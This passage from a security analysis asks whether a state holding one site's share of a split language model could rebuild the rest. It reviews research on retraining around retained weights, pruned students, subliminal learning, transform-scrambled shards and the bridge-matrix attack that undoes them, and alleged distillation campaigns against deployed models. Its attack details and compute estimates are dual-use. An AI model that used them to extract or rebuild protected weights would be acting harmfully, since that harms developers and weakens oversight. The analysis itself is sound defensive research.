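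By that standard, SOLID has withstood attackers who used very little data and training. For Llama 2 70B, the attacker went through the 51,000 examples three times in batches of 128, or about 1,200 training steps. At no more than 512 tokens each, those examples contain at most 26 million tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, some 77,000 times as many. Even the largest attack set, with 500,000 examples, is nearly 8,000 times smaller than Meta's pretraining set. The attacker also used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning but low for training new layers from scratch.

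The full-secrecy benchmark is weak for the same reason. When everything was hidden, the attacker had to train all 69 billion weights of Llama 2 70B from random values on those 26 million tokens, which was bound to fail. Anyone seriously trying to copy a secret model through queries would start from the best open-weight model available and have a working surrogate from the first day. So the finding that SOLID is as secure as hiding the whole model applies only to an attacker who does not use other people's models.

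The small budget also explains why these results seem to contradict those of Qaiss and colleagues, whose attacker needed fewer training images the more early layers of an image classifier they had recovered. Those networks were small enough to train from scratch on 50,000 images, so any saving from genuine layers showed up as fewer images needed. The 51,000 examples used on Llama 2 70B were thousands of times too few to train the model with or without its first six layers, so the experiment could not have detected even a large saving.

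## Retraining around retained weights: locked models and pruned students

The attackers who tried to rebuild hidden layers of Llama 2 had at most a few hundred million tokens to train on. Other researchers have kept part of a model's weights and trained for much longer with the full model as teacher, in one case on 380 billion tokens, mostly with success. But none of them started with only a block of consecutive layers, as a state that had seized one site would.

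### Relearning the feed-forward networks of Qwen3-0.6B

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DLR-Lock, a method meant to let developers publish the weights of a model that anyone can run but few have the resources to fine-tune. It replaces each feed-forward network with a chain of about 140 thin layers that computes nearly the same function with a similar number of weights. Running the chain takes little extra memory, but training it requires storing the intermediate results of every thin layer.

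An attacker can respond by turning the chains back into ordinary feed-forward networks, which Sakamoto and colleagues call reverse distillation. They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 596 million weights. The attacker copied everything outside the feed-forward networks from the locked model, including the attention weights in all 28 layers. The feed-forward networks, about 263 million weights or 44 per cent of the model, started from random values. Training had two phases:

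1. Regression: the attacker runs the locked model, records the vectors that enter and leave each chain, and trains each replacement separately to give the same outputs.
2. Distillation: the attacker puts the replacements into the model and trains them together to match the locked model's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

The team tried combinations of up to 500,000 regression steps and 300,000 distillation steps. Of those that reached the lowest band of perplexity, the one needing the least computation used 50,000 regression steps and 300,000 distillation steps. It took 7.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, not counting the teacher's calculations. That is slightly more than locking the model had taken, and about 50 times as much as one ordinary fine-tuning run. It used about 2.7 billion tokens, or ten for each missing weight.

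This is about a fifth of the compute-optimal pretraining budget for a model of this size, which is the amount of training that makes the best use of the available compute. Sakamoto and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because perplexity was still falling at the largest budget they tried.

The figure does not show how much work the retained weights saved, because the team did not distil a student of the same size that started entirely from random weights for comparison. The compute-optimal budget is also only a rough comparison, since a new model trained on that budget might well be worse than Qwen3-0.6B.

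In one respect, the attacker had a harder task than a state would. The thin chains had adapted to one another during locking, so an ordinary feed-forward network might not be able to reproduce them exactly. A state rebuilding missing layers knows that a perfect solution exists, because the original layers are one.

Sakamoto and colleagues also consider an attacker who recovers only some of the layers and leaves the rest locked. They expect the cost to fall between the cost of recovering every layer and the cost of fine-tuning the locked model directly, but they did not measure it. A measurement would have been of little use for understanding a seizure anyway, because the locked layers would still work.

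### What internal activations add

The regression phase needs the vectors inside the model. Sakamoto and colleagues' attacker could read them because the locked model ran on the attacker's own machine. A state that queries a deployed model usually cannot read them, and logged traffic between sites would give it only the vectors passed from one site to the next. With those, it could fit a block of 20 missing layers as a whole, but not each network in the block separately.

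Of the combinations that worked well in the attack, the one needing the least arithmetic used only about 4 per cent of it on regression. Increasing regression to 500,000 steps was never worth the extra computation. A moderate amount apparently helps, but distillation contributes most of the improvement.

The locking procedure itself gives clearer evidence, because it is the same kind of problem in the other direction. The developer keeps the attention weights and the token table, and trains new feed-forward modules with the original model as teacher. Skipping regression gave a worse result at every computing budget. Regression alone was not enough either, as these results for Qwen3-0.6B after 500,000 regression steps show:

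| Distillation steps | Tokens used in distillation | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 182 |
| 10,000 | 82 million | 26.9 |
| 30,000 | 246 million | 25.1 |
| 100,000 | 819 million | 23.5 |
| 300,000 | 2.5 billion | 21.5 |
| original model | – | 21.5 |

With regression alone, each new module fit closely, but the small errors compounded through 28 layers. A short distillation then recovered most of the lost performance, and recovering the last few points took 30 times as many tokens.

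Perplexity can recover before knowledge does. Sakamoto and colleagues locked three sizes of Qwen3, using the same 819 million distillation tokens for each. On MMLU, the smallest model fell from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent, the 1.7-billion-weight model from 55.4 to 48.5, and the 8-billion-weight model from 73.0 to 58.1. Yet the largest model's perplexity on the type of text used in distillation rose only from 8.6 to 9.1. They attribute the MMLU loss partly to the fixed budget, which gave the largest model far fewer tokens per weight, and partly to the difference between their text and Qwen's private training data.

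### A distillation attack that could hardly have worked

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, reported a failed distillation that looks like strong evidence against this kind of attack. They had proposed TaylorMLP, the weight-altering scheme that Yang and colleagues later undid, and wanted to show that distillation could not recover the original feed-forward weights. In Llama-3-8B they hid 70 per cent of the last matrix in each feed-forward network, a total of 1.31 billion weights, or about 16 per cent of the model. The attacker kept everything else, gave the hidden weights random values and trained the model to match the original's output probabilities.

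The resulting model had a perplexity of 257 on WikiText-2, compared with 12.7 for the original. When asked to fill gaps in a passage, it repeated one meaningless string.

The attacker's limited training explains most, and perhaps all, of this. The attacker trained for one pass over 35,600 documents from C4, a public collection of web text. Even at 1,000 tokens per document, that would be one token for every 37 missing weights. The attack on Qwen3-0.6B used about 370 times as many tokens per missing weight.

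The failure looks almost inevitable given the learning rate. With 64 documents per step, the run lasted about 560 steps, and the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to zero. Wang and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so a hidden weight could change by about 0.003 in total. Random starting weights in models of this kind are typically around 0.02 in size. If they used that scale, the hidden weights ended close to their starting values, and the result mostly reflects how badly random weights damage a model.

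They also tried relearning the hidden weights of two other models from labelled questions. On MMLU's four-option questions, the retrained Mistral-7B scored 12 per cent and Phi-2 scored 7 per cent, both worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. These experiments show that a small-scale attack fails, but they did not test one that uses billions of tokens.

### Pruned students

Developers have a commercial reason to retrain around retained weights, because training one large model and cutting it down is cheaper than training a model of each size from scratch. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how NVIDIA made its Minitron models this way from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion weights.

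They first ran 1,024 text samples through the large model and scored its parts by how strongly each responded, including attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), the intermediate units of the feed-forward networks and the positions of the internal vector. They deleted the lowest-scoring parts, leaving smaller matrices of original weights. Then they retrained the smaller model to match the original's logits, without the usual objective of predicting the real next token.

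Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the method to two models that other companies had trained on private data. The table gives the main results from both papers:

| Student | Teacher | Student's size relative to teacher | Retraining tokens | MMLU, student | MMLU, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | 53% | 94 billion | 63.8 | 66.6 |
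| Minitron 4B, cut from Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | 27% | a further 94 billion | 58.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, narrower layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 94 billion | 60.5 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, half the layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 94 billion | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| MN-Minitron 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | 69% | 380 billion | 69.5 | 69.0 |

NVIDIA usually cites a 40-fold reduction in training tokens. Minitron 8B took 94 billion tokens, while Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model trained from scratch, took 3.8 trillion and scored only 54.7 on MMLU. MN-Minitron 8B took 380 billion, against 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B. These models differ in data and design as well as in starting weights, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the retained weights help.

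The computing involved is modest for a state. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, estimates that making Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B took 194 billion tokens, including preparation of the teacher. On about 256 graphics processors, that would take 2.3 to 7.5 days.

Muralidharan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in an early test. They cut Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 billion weights in several ways, retrained each version on only 1.8 billion tokens, and compared these with a model of similar size that had started from random weights. The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

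| Starting point | Distillation loss before retraining | After 1.8 billion tokens | Final perplexity (calculated from the loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower layers | 6.33 | 0.37 | 7.8 |
| Half the layers removed | 8.35 | 0.49 | 8.6 |
| Random weights | 12.27 | 2.34 | 52 |

With a small training budget, retained weights make a large difference. In a longer test on students of 4 billion weights, retained weights alone were not enough. After ordinary training on 150 billion tokens, a student with random weights scored 24.4 on MMLU and a pruned student scored 24.6, while guessing would score 25. A pruned student that learned from the teacher's logits reached 37.8 with the same amount of computing. The large gain came from combining retained weights with a teacher, though the test did not include a student with random weights that learned from the teacher.

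### Why a pruned model is an easier start than a seized stage

Minitron 4B has 27 per cent of its teacher's weights, almost the same share as one of the four sites holds in the worked example, but the quarter seized by the state would be much harder to use.

The weights in a pruned student all start from trained values, so retraining only has to adjust them. The student also has a complete path from text to logits, in which all the parts use the same coordinates. Before any retraining, it performs very badly. Nemotron-4 cut to 8 billion weights with the best scoring rule had a loss of 7.18, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,300. Assigning equal probability to all 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45, so some signal does pass through the whole pruned network. This lets each training step move every weight in a useful direction.

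A state that held site 2 would have random weights on both sides of its fragment, so no signal would get through at first. The corrections to layers 1 to 20 would also have to pass back through layers 41 to 80 before those layers had learned anything.

Results also depend heavily on which parts of the model developers keep. With the worst of Muralidharan and colleagues' nine scoring rules, the loss right after pruning was 10.55 instead of 7.18. When Sreenivas and colleagues removed 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B by scoring each layer separately, the model did no better than chance on WinoGrande, a two-option test. Removing 16 consecutive layers left it at 59.5 per cent. They found that the layers at the beginning and end of the stack were the most important, and a state that seized site 2 or site 3 would have neither.

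The state might try to make something like a pruned student by adding a new token table and a new final matrix to its 20 layers. That would need only about 524 million new weights, against 52 billion for the full model. Nobody has published such a test, and the pruning results are discouraging. Muralidharan and colleagues removed layers from a 32-layer model one at a time, retraining it after each removal. Its MMLU score stayed fairly steady down to 26 layers but had fallen sharply at 20. Keeping only 20 of 80 layers is a much deeper cut, and both ends of the model would be missing. The Llama student with half its teacher's layers also scored only 16.8 on maths problems, against the teacher's 48.6.

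Even a working small student would be less capable than the deployed model. Pruning researchers accept that because they want a cheaper model. A state that wanted a near-complete copy would still have to train the other three-quarters of the weights.

### What the teacher has to supply

All these developers ran the teacher on their own machines, which gave them two things that a customer of a deployed model lacks.

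The first is the full list of logits. Muralidharan and colleagues tried using only the teacher's highest logits at each position, and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they kept 100 or fewer. Sakamoto and colleagues used 1,000, while most commercial APIs now return only one log-probability per token. The teachers in these experiments also gave a prediction at every position of ordinary web text, while an API that gives predictions only for its own output would limit the state to text the model had written. The token counts above are therefore probably lower than a state would need, and could be far too low if the API returned only text.

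The developers could also adapt the teacher to their training text. Sreenivas and colleagues did not have the original training data for Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, and found that both models were poorer teachers on NVIDIA's text. They fixed this by first training each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of that text, which they call teacher correction. Teacher correction requires the teacher's weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts that much text.

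Sakamoto and colleagues measured what happens without such a correction. They repeated reverse distillation with logits alone, on 10 billion tokens from three sources:

| Text used for distillation | Perplexity of the recovered model |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, the text used to lock the model | 15.20 |
| C4, cleaned | 15.70 |
| C4, raw | 16.05 |

The gap appeared at every budget but was small. The wrong text slows recovery but does not prevent it, at least for a small model that keeps more than half its weights.

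Some host states might have the training text. In pipeline training, sites 1 and 4 both need it, while sites 2 and 3 handle only vectors. If site 1 or 4 stored the text it received, a seizure there could yield much of the training data along with the weights.

### Students that share the teacher's starting weights

A student can sometimes learn more from a teacher's answers if both began from the same weights. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case they named subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any reference to the animal. A student trained on the numbers acquired the preference too. The effect did not appear between models with independent starting weights.

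In the theoretical explanation, the teacher is the shared starting model plus a small change. If a student starts from the same model and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated text, each small training step tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher moved. If this applied to a seizure, a state might get far more from each answer than the text alone would suggest.

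Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what exactly the two models have to share. They used families of small models, Pythia (160 million weights) and OLMo (one billion), whose members differ in their random starting weights, in their training data, or in both. The table shows how often the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the median gain in those cases, in percentage points of probability:

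| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| training data only (for Pythia, its order) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary. They helped in Pythia and made no clear difference in OLMo. Sharing the whole trained model helped much more in both families. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage.

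Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

A fragment probably could not give a state this advantage. The explanation assumes that the student starts from exactly the same weights as the teacher and that the teacher has moved only a short way from them. A student built around site 2 would have 20 layers that already match the teacher's and need no training, and 60 layers with random weights. The experiments also measured a preference for one animal, and nobody has shown that shared weights reduce the data needed to copy a model's general abilities.

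Even if the seized site held the settings that generated the original random weights, they would put the state in the table's second row at best. Tang and colleagues also found that a student has to be partly trained before it can pick up these signals. Pythia students with 2,000 of their 143,000 pretraining steps complete acquired almost nothing from teachers trained for much longer, even when they learned from full probabilities. The ability appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A student started from a complete checkpoint well past that point could benefit, since later Pythia checkpoints learned readily from teachers built on other late checkpoints of the same model.

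## Model shards made incompatible by random transforms

The weights that survived in the retraining experiments all came from one version of a model, so they were compatible with one another. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a way to split a model so that pieces taken at different times are incompatible, and measures how much training an attacker would need to make a full set of mismatched pieces work. That attacker holds every layer but no two that match, whereas a state that has seized one site holds only a quarter of the layers, all of which match.

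### Collecting a model one stage at a time

The work comes from Pluralis Research, which builds systems for training models over the internet, and follows up Long's earlier proposal for a commercial model trained jointly by paid participants. Strangers contribute computers, and the system randomly assigns each one to a pipeline stage. Several computers hold copies of each stage in case one drops out. An attacker with a small share of the computers will almost never hold every stage at once, but can collect them all over time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name to receive a different stage.

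Suppose the attacker controls 1 per cent of the computers, and the model has 20 stages with 10 copies each. If the system reassigns stages every round, Long and colleagues' formula gives the attacker a 99.9 per cent chance of having all 20 stages after 100 rounds.

### How the transforms cancel out

The defence is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model computes. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by a matrix *A*, and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix *B*. At regular intervals, the first stage draws a random invertible matrix *T* and sends it to the second. The first replaces *A* with *TA*, the second replaces *B* with *BT*⁻¹, and both delete *T*. The output stays the same because (*BT*⁻¹)(*TA*) = *BA*, but the vectors passed between the stages are now in different coordinates.

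In a made-up example, the input is (1, 1), the first transform is the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the second is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

| Weights | *A* | *B* | Vector crossing the boundary | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before any transform | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (7, 3) |
| after the first | (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 2.2) | (0.4, 2.2), (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 3) | (7, 3) |
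| after the second | (−0.8, −2.2), (0.6, 0.4) | (−2.2, 0.4), (−0.8, 0.6) | (−3, 1) | (7, 3) |
| *A* from the first row, *B* from the third | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (−2.2, 0.4), (−0.8, 0.6) | (3, 1) | (−6.2, −1.8) |

An attacker who combines the oldest *A* with the newest *B* gets the wrong answer. To make them fit together, the attacker needs the product of the two transforms, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. In the example, its rows are (−0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Someone who joined the second stage just in time for the latest transform knows that transform but not the previous one. Like the unknown matrix *G* in final-layer extraction, the bridge matrix is a change of coordinates that does not show in the model's outputs.

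The transforms hide nothing from someone who has the weights on both sides of a boundary, taken at the same moment. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that, for inserted matrices in general, multiplying the two neighbouring matrices together removes the insertion. In the first three rows of the table, *BA* is the same matrix, with rows (2, 5) and (1, 2). A state that seized two neighbouring sites on the same day would therefore have 40 layers that worked together.

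Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the scheme must also convert that vector to the output's coordinates. It does this with matrices on the path around the layer that depend on the transforms at both ends of the layer. An attacker therefore cannot match one end of a stage to January's weights and the other end to March's.

Participants know the latest transform, so they can convert weights one step forwards or backwards in time. An attacker must therefore obtain every stage within three consecutive steps. The chance of this is about (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)<sup>*S*</sup>, where *T* here is the number of time steps, *p* the attacker's share of the computers, *R* the number of copies of each stage and *S* the number of stages. In the earlier example, the chance is about 1 in 29,000 over a million steps, which take nearly a year with a transform every 30 seconds.

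The schemes for protecting models on phones used much lighter scrambling, such as shuffling columns. Zhou and colleagues explain that the enclave has to undo the scrambling for every query, and undoing a dense random matrix would take as much computation as the calculation being offloaded. In a pipeline, the next stage's weights already contain the inverse, so undoing a dense matrix takes no extra computation.

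### What the transforms cost to run

Long and colleagues measured the cost of running Llama 3.2 1B (an open model with about one billion weights) with a transform every 30 seconds. They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, and give the cost of training with a transform every 100 steps:

| Extra cost | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 3% | 1.6% |
| Bandwidth | about 0.1% | – |
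| GPU memory | 10% | under 1% |

One transform took 0.05 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, nearly all of it to generate the random matrix. That is 0.2 per cent of 30 seconds, so the 3 per cent figure probably covers all 16 of the model's layers. The work grows roughly with the cube of the hidden dimension, so a transform for a model as wide as Llama 2 70B would take about 64 times as long, or about three seconds. A project with four fixed sites could apply transforms much less often, since nobody can move between sites every few minutes.

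Every transform also adds a little rounding error. After 10,000 transforms, perplexity had changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit weights, but in 16-bit formats the errors eventually made the model unusable. Keeping a high-precision copy on disk and making a fresh 16-bit copy after each transform solved the problem.

The recommended transforms are random rotations and reflections, which never stretch a vector, so rounding error grows in proportion to the number of transforms instead of exponentially. GPT-2 models trained with these transforms reached almost the same loss as those trained without them (3.27 against 3.28 for the smallest). Transforms that also stretch vectors were slightly harder to attack but damaged training. Stretching of up to about 10 per cent raised the largest model's final loss from 3.16 to 4.48.

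### Retraining a complete but mismatched set

To test the defence, Long and colleagues treated every layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and gave the attacker all of them, with a mismatch at each boundary. They ran the test on the weights Meta released and on a model they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The stitched models started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights.

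The attacker then trained the stitched model on FineWeb with ordinary next-token prediction. Compared with training from random weights, this saved at most 40 per cent of the compute needed to reach a perplexity of 20, close to the 19 or so that Meta's original scored. It saved at most 20 per cent of the compute needed to reach the lower, better perplexity of 17, taking about 16 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

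Long and colleagues express such results as an excludability ratio, the compute an attacker needs to produce an equivalent model divided by the compute that trained the original. The attacker's total includes any compute spent taking part in the project. "Equivalent" means within a chosen tolerance, such as half a point of perplexity. A ratio of 1 means that the stolen pieces save the attacker no compute, and a ratio near 0 means that the attacker needs almost none.

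The definition assumes the best possible attack, and nobody knows what that is. The experiment tried only ordinary training of the stitched model, with a search for the best learning rate, so the true ratio can only be the same as the measured one or lower. Long and colleagues do not report trying the obvious alternative of freezing the stolen weights and training only the bridge matrices. Llama 3.2 1B has a hidden dimension of 2,048, so each matrix would have about 4 million entries, and the 15 between its layers would have about 63 million in total, compared with more than a billion weights in the model.

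### The cheap way to realign stages

They found one attack that would bring the ratio close to zero. The attacker needs the vectors that crossed a boundary at two different times while the model was processing the same input. Each later vector is the earlier one multiplied by the bridge matrix, so enough such pairs determine the matrix.

In the two-by-two example, two inputs are enough to recover the bridge matrix. For the input (1, 1), the vector crossing the boundary was (3, 1) before any transform and (−3, 1) after the second transform. For the input (1, 0), it was (1, 0) before and (−0.8, 0.6) after, and the latter is the bridge matrix's first column. Subtracting three times (−0.8, 0.6) from (−3, 1) gives the second column, (−0.6, −0.8). A model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 needs 2,048 independent vectors, which a few thousand tokens could supply.

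Long and colleagues think a project can avoid this attack because it sends data to its pipelines at random, so the same input is very unlikely to reach the attacker twice. During training, the weights would also change in between. An attacker who controlled an earlier stage both times could send the same fake vectors, but the project could compare each computer's outputs with earlier ones and with those of other copies of the stage, and expel whoever sent the fakes.

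This argument is weaker for a host state that can query the deployed model. The state chooses its own prompts and can send the same ones on two dates, and computers in its territory handle the resulting vectors. If it recorded those vectors before the partners cut it off, it could have the matching pairs that the scheme depends on keeping from attackers. It might not need those pairs, because a permanent site takes part in every transform at its own boundaries. If the state kept those transforms instead of deleting them, it could convert an old copy of a neighbouring site's weights to fit its own. A state that held only site 2 still couldn't join sites 3 and 4.

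### What the test shows about a seized site

The transforms make little difference to a state that has only the weights from one site. Its 20 layers were all taken at the same moment, so they work together. It would have to train the other 60 from random weights even without the transforms, and new layers can learn whatever coordinates the seized ones use. Long and colleagues mention the case closest to this one, in which an attacker holds a large consistent subset of the weights, freezes it and trains the rest. They say only that this would take some fraction of the original compute, and they do not measure it.

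The 60 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate for a seizure. The state's task is harder in one respect, because it lacks three-quarters of the weights, whereas the attacker in the test started with all of them in scrambled form. But the test broke every boundary, while a model split between four sites has only three breaks, which may be much easier to repair. Long and colleagues found that the best learning rate was close to the usual rate for fine-tuning when a few boundaries were mismatched, and close to the rate for training from scratch when many were, but they published results only for the case with many mismatches.

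Work on joining different models also suggests that one break is a modest problem. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected the lower layers of GPT-2 small to the upper layers of GPT-2 medium through a single trained matrix and a constant shift. The combined model's loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model and 2.77 for the medium one. Between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the loss rose by 8 per cent in one direction and 39 per cent in the other. But they trained the matrix on both models' vectors for the same text, and an attacker with mismatched stages may have no such pairs.

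Query access might lower the 60 per cent, but nobody has tested this. The attacker in the experiment learned only from public text. Training on the deployed model's output probabilities would probably help, as it did with the pruned Minitron students, but an API that returned only text would help less. The deployed model's answers could supplement public text but not replace it, because a large model needs more answers than a customer could plausibly collect. At 20 tokens per weight, 80 per cent of the training for a model the size of Llama 2 70B would take about 1.1 trillion tokens.

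The test used a model with about a billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The experiments ran on a single machine and did not cover side channels such as timing. The security argument also depends on most participants being honest and any attacker controlling a tiny share of the computers. Long and colleagues want 3*pR* to stay below about 0.2. With four sites and one copy of each stage, a single host state has a quarter of the computers, which puts 3*pR* at 0.75. The sites also do not rotate at random.

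Long and colleagues think that a ratio above 0.1 would very probably put the model out of reach of individual attackers and coalitions. A government can afford much more, and it would also have the seized computers. If the four sites were equally powerful, the government could do 60 per cent of the original training on the seized computers in 2.4 times the original period, provided it could keep them running.

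An older public version of the model would weaken the protection further. The state could estimate the accumulated transforms at the boundaries of its shard by finding the matrix that best converts the old version's layers into the corresponding seized layers. The attackers of Zhou and colleagues used a public ancestor in a similar way to undo lighter scrambling, but nobody has tried this against dense random matrices.

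### The price for a state-run project

The scheme would help protect a project run by several governments against an adversary that obtained shards from different sites at different times, for example through a second seizure months after the first or from an old backup. It adds little computing overhead, but the governments would have to give up some things.

Long and colleagues could not train with Adam, for years the standard method for large language models. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to convert that average to new coordinates. They instead used Muon, a newer method that avoids this problem.

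Backups would also be harder, because copies that the sites made at different times would not work together. To be able to recover from a failure, a project would need all four sites to save their weights at the same moment, and anyone who collected those compatible copies would have the whole model.

Changing or stopping the model would require cooperation. Long presents joint control as an advantage because no single participant could remove a model's safeguards. But he considers what he calls the "No-Off Problem" the main risk of such systems. The model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold every stage, so shutting it down could require nearly all of them to withdraw at about the same time. A four-site project without spare copies would have the opposite weakness, since any one site could stop the model by disconnecting.

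Losing the ability to inspect the weights may be the most serious drawback for a project that wants its partners to check one another's work. Long and colleagues warn that their scheme prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations, such as checking internal activations for unwanted correlations. They add that it could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown or forensic analysis. As remedies, they suggest having a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and continuously publishing test results, both of which rely on observing the model from the outside.

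A monitor that detects a particular pattern in the vectors sent between two sites would also stop working after the next transform unless someone converted it with the same matrix. Inspectors could receive each matrix, but they would then hold the secret that keeps the pieces from fitting together.

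## Distillation campaigns against deployed models, 2024 to 2026

American AI developers and the US government allege that Chinese companies trained their own models on millions of answers from Claude, GPT and other deployed models. The companies did not have those models' weights, so the campaigns are the best public evidence of what a state could achieve with query access alone.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

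Distillation changes the student's weights to reduce its loss on the teacher's answers. If the student receives the teacher's full list of probabilities, the loss at each position in the text is

−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *q<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's probability for token *i*, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student receives only the token *k* that the teacher produced, the loss is −ln *q<sub>k</sub>*, the same as in ordinary pretraining.

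Suppose that after the words "The cat sat on the", a teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "floor" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With full probabilities the loss is 0.90, and it would fall to 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A training step pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the student's probability:

| What the student receives | Push on "mat" | Push on "sofa" | Push on "floor" |
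|---|---|---|---|
| all three probabilities | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| the word "mat" | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| the word "sofa" | −0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| the word "floor" | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

Only the first row is right every time. When the teacher produces "floor", the student learns to make "mat" less likely, although its probability was already too low. But if the teacher picks words at random according to its probabilities, the last three rows average out to the first. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text as from full probabilities, but text is much noisier, so the student needs many more answers for the noise to cancel.

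### The cost of matching a teacher of equal size

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how good a student becomes with a given number of tokens. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from random weights and received the teachers' full probabilities. One formula fitted the results to within about 1 per cent:

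*L<sub>S</sub>* = *L<sub>T</sub>* + *c* (*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>

Here *L<sub>S</sub>* and *L<sub>T</sub>* are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, *N* is the number of weights in the student, and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. *A*, *B* and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor *c* depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student.

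The second term is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as *D* grows, but each improvement takes more tokens than the last. If β were 0.5, for example, halving *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> would take four times as many tokens. Past a certain point, the student got worse as the teacher improved, because a weak student cannot closely match a much stronger teacher. That would matter to a state whose own model was much smaller than the one it was querying.

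Distillation gave a better student than ordinary training with a modest number of tokens, but ordinary training always caught up with enough tokens. Catching up took longer for larger students.

Training a student from random weights to match an equally large teacher should take about as much computation as pretraining, to within a small factor. This is a rough estimate based on Busbridge and colleagues' formula for the computation used in distillation, since they do not say how many tokens such a student needs. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it once. Pretraining the teacher therefore took three units of computation per token, while distillation takes four because the teacher must also be run on each token. Distillation saves computation only if the student needs fewer than three-quarters as many tokens as the teacher did. It may well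 need fewer, but distillation's advantage over ordinary training shrinks as the number of tokens grows, so the saving is probably not large.

A state that queried another developer's model would not have to run the teacher, but it would have to collect the teacher's outputs. The usual rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight gives 1.4 trillion tokens for a model the size of Llama 2 70B and 20 trillion for one with a trillion weights. NVIDIA's Minitron students needed only 94 billion tokens, but they started with the teacher's weights and learned from its full logits.

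### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

The first prominent distillation accusations followed the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in early 2025. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), critics accused DeepSeek of training on American models' outputs, DeepSeek's researchers later rebutted this, and the accusations then returned.

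In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (roughly, a request and its answer) with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, mostly for coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, some of which had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades to train another model.

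In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

Anthropic's threat report of September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives much higher numbers:

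| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
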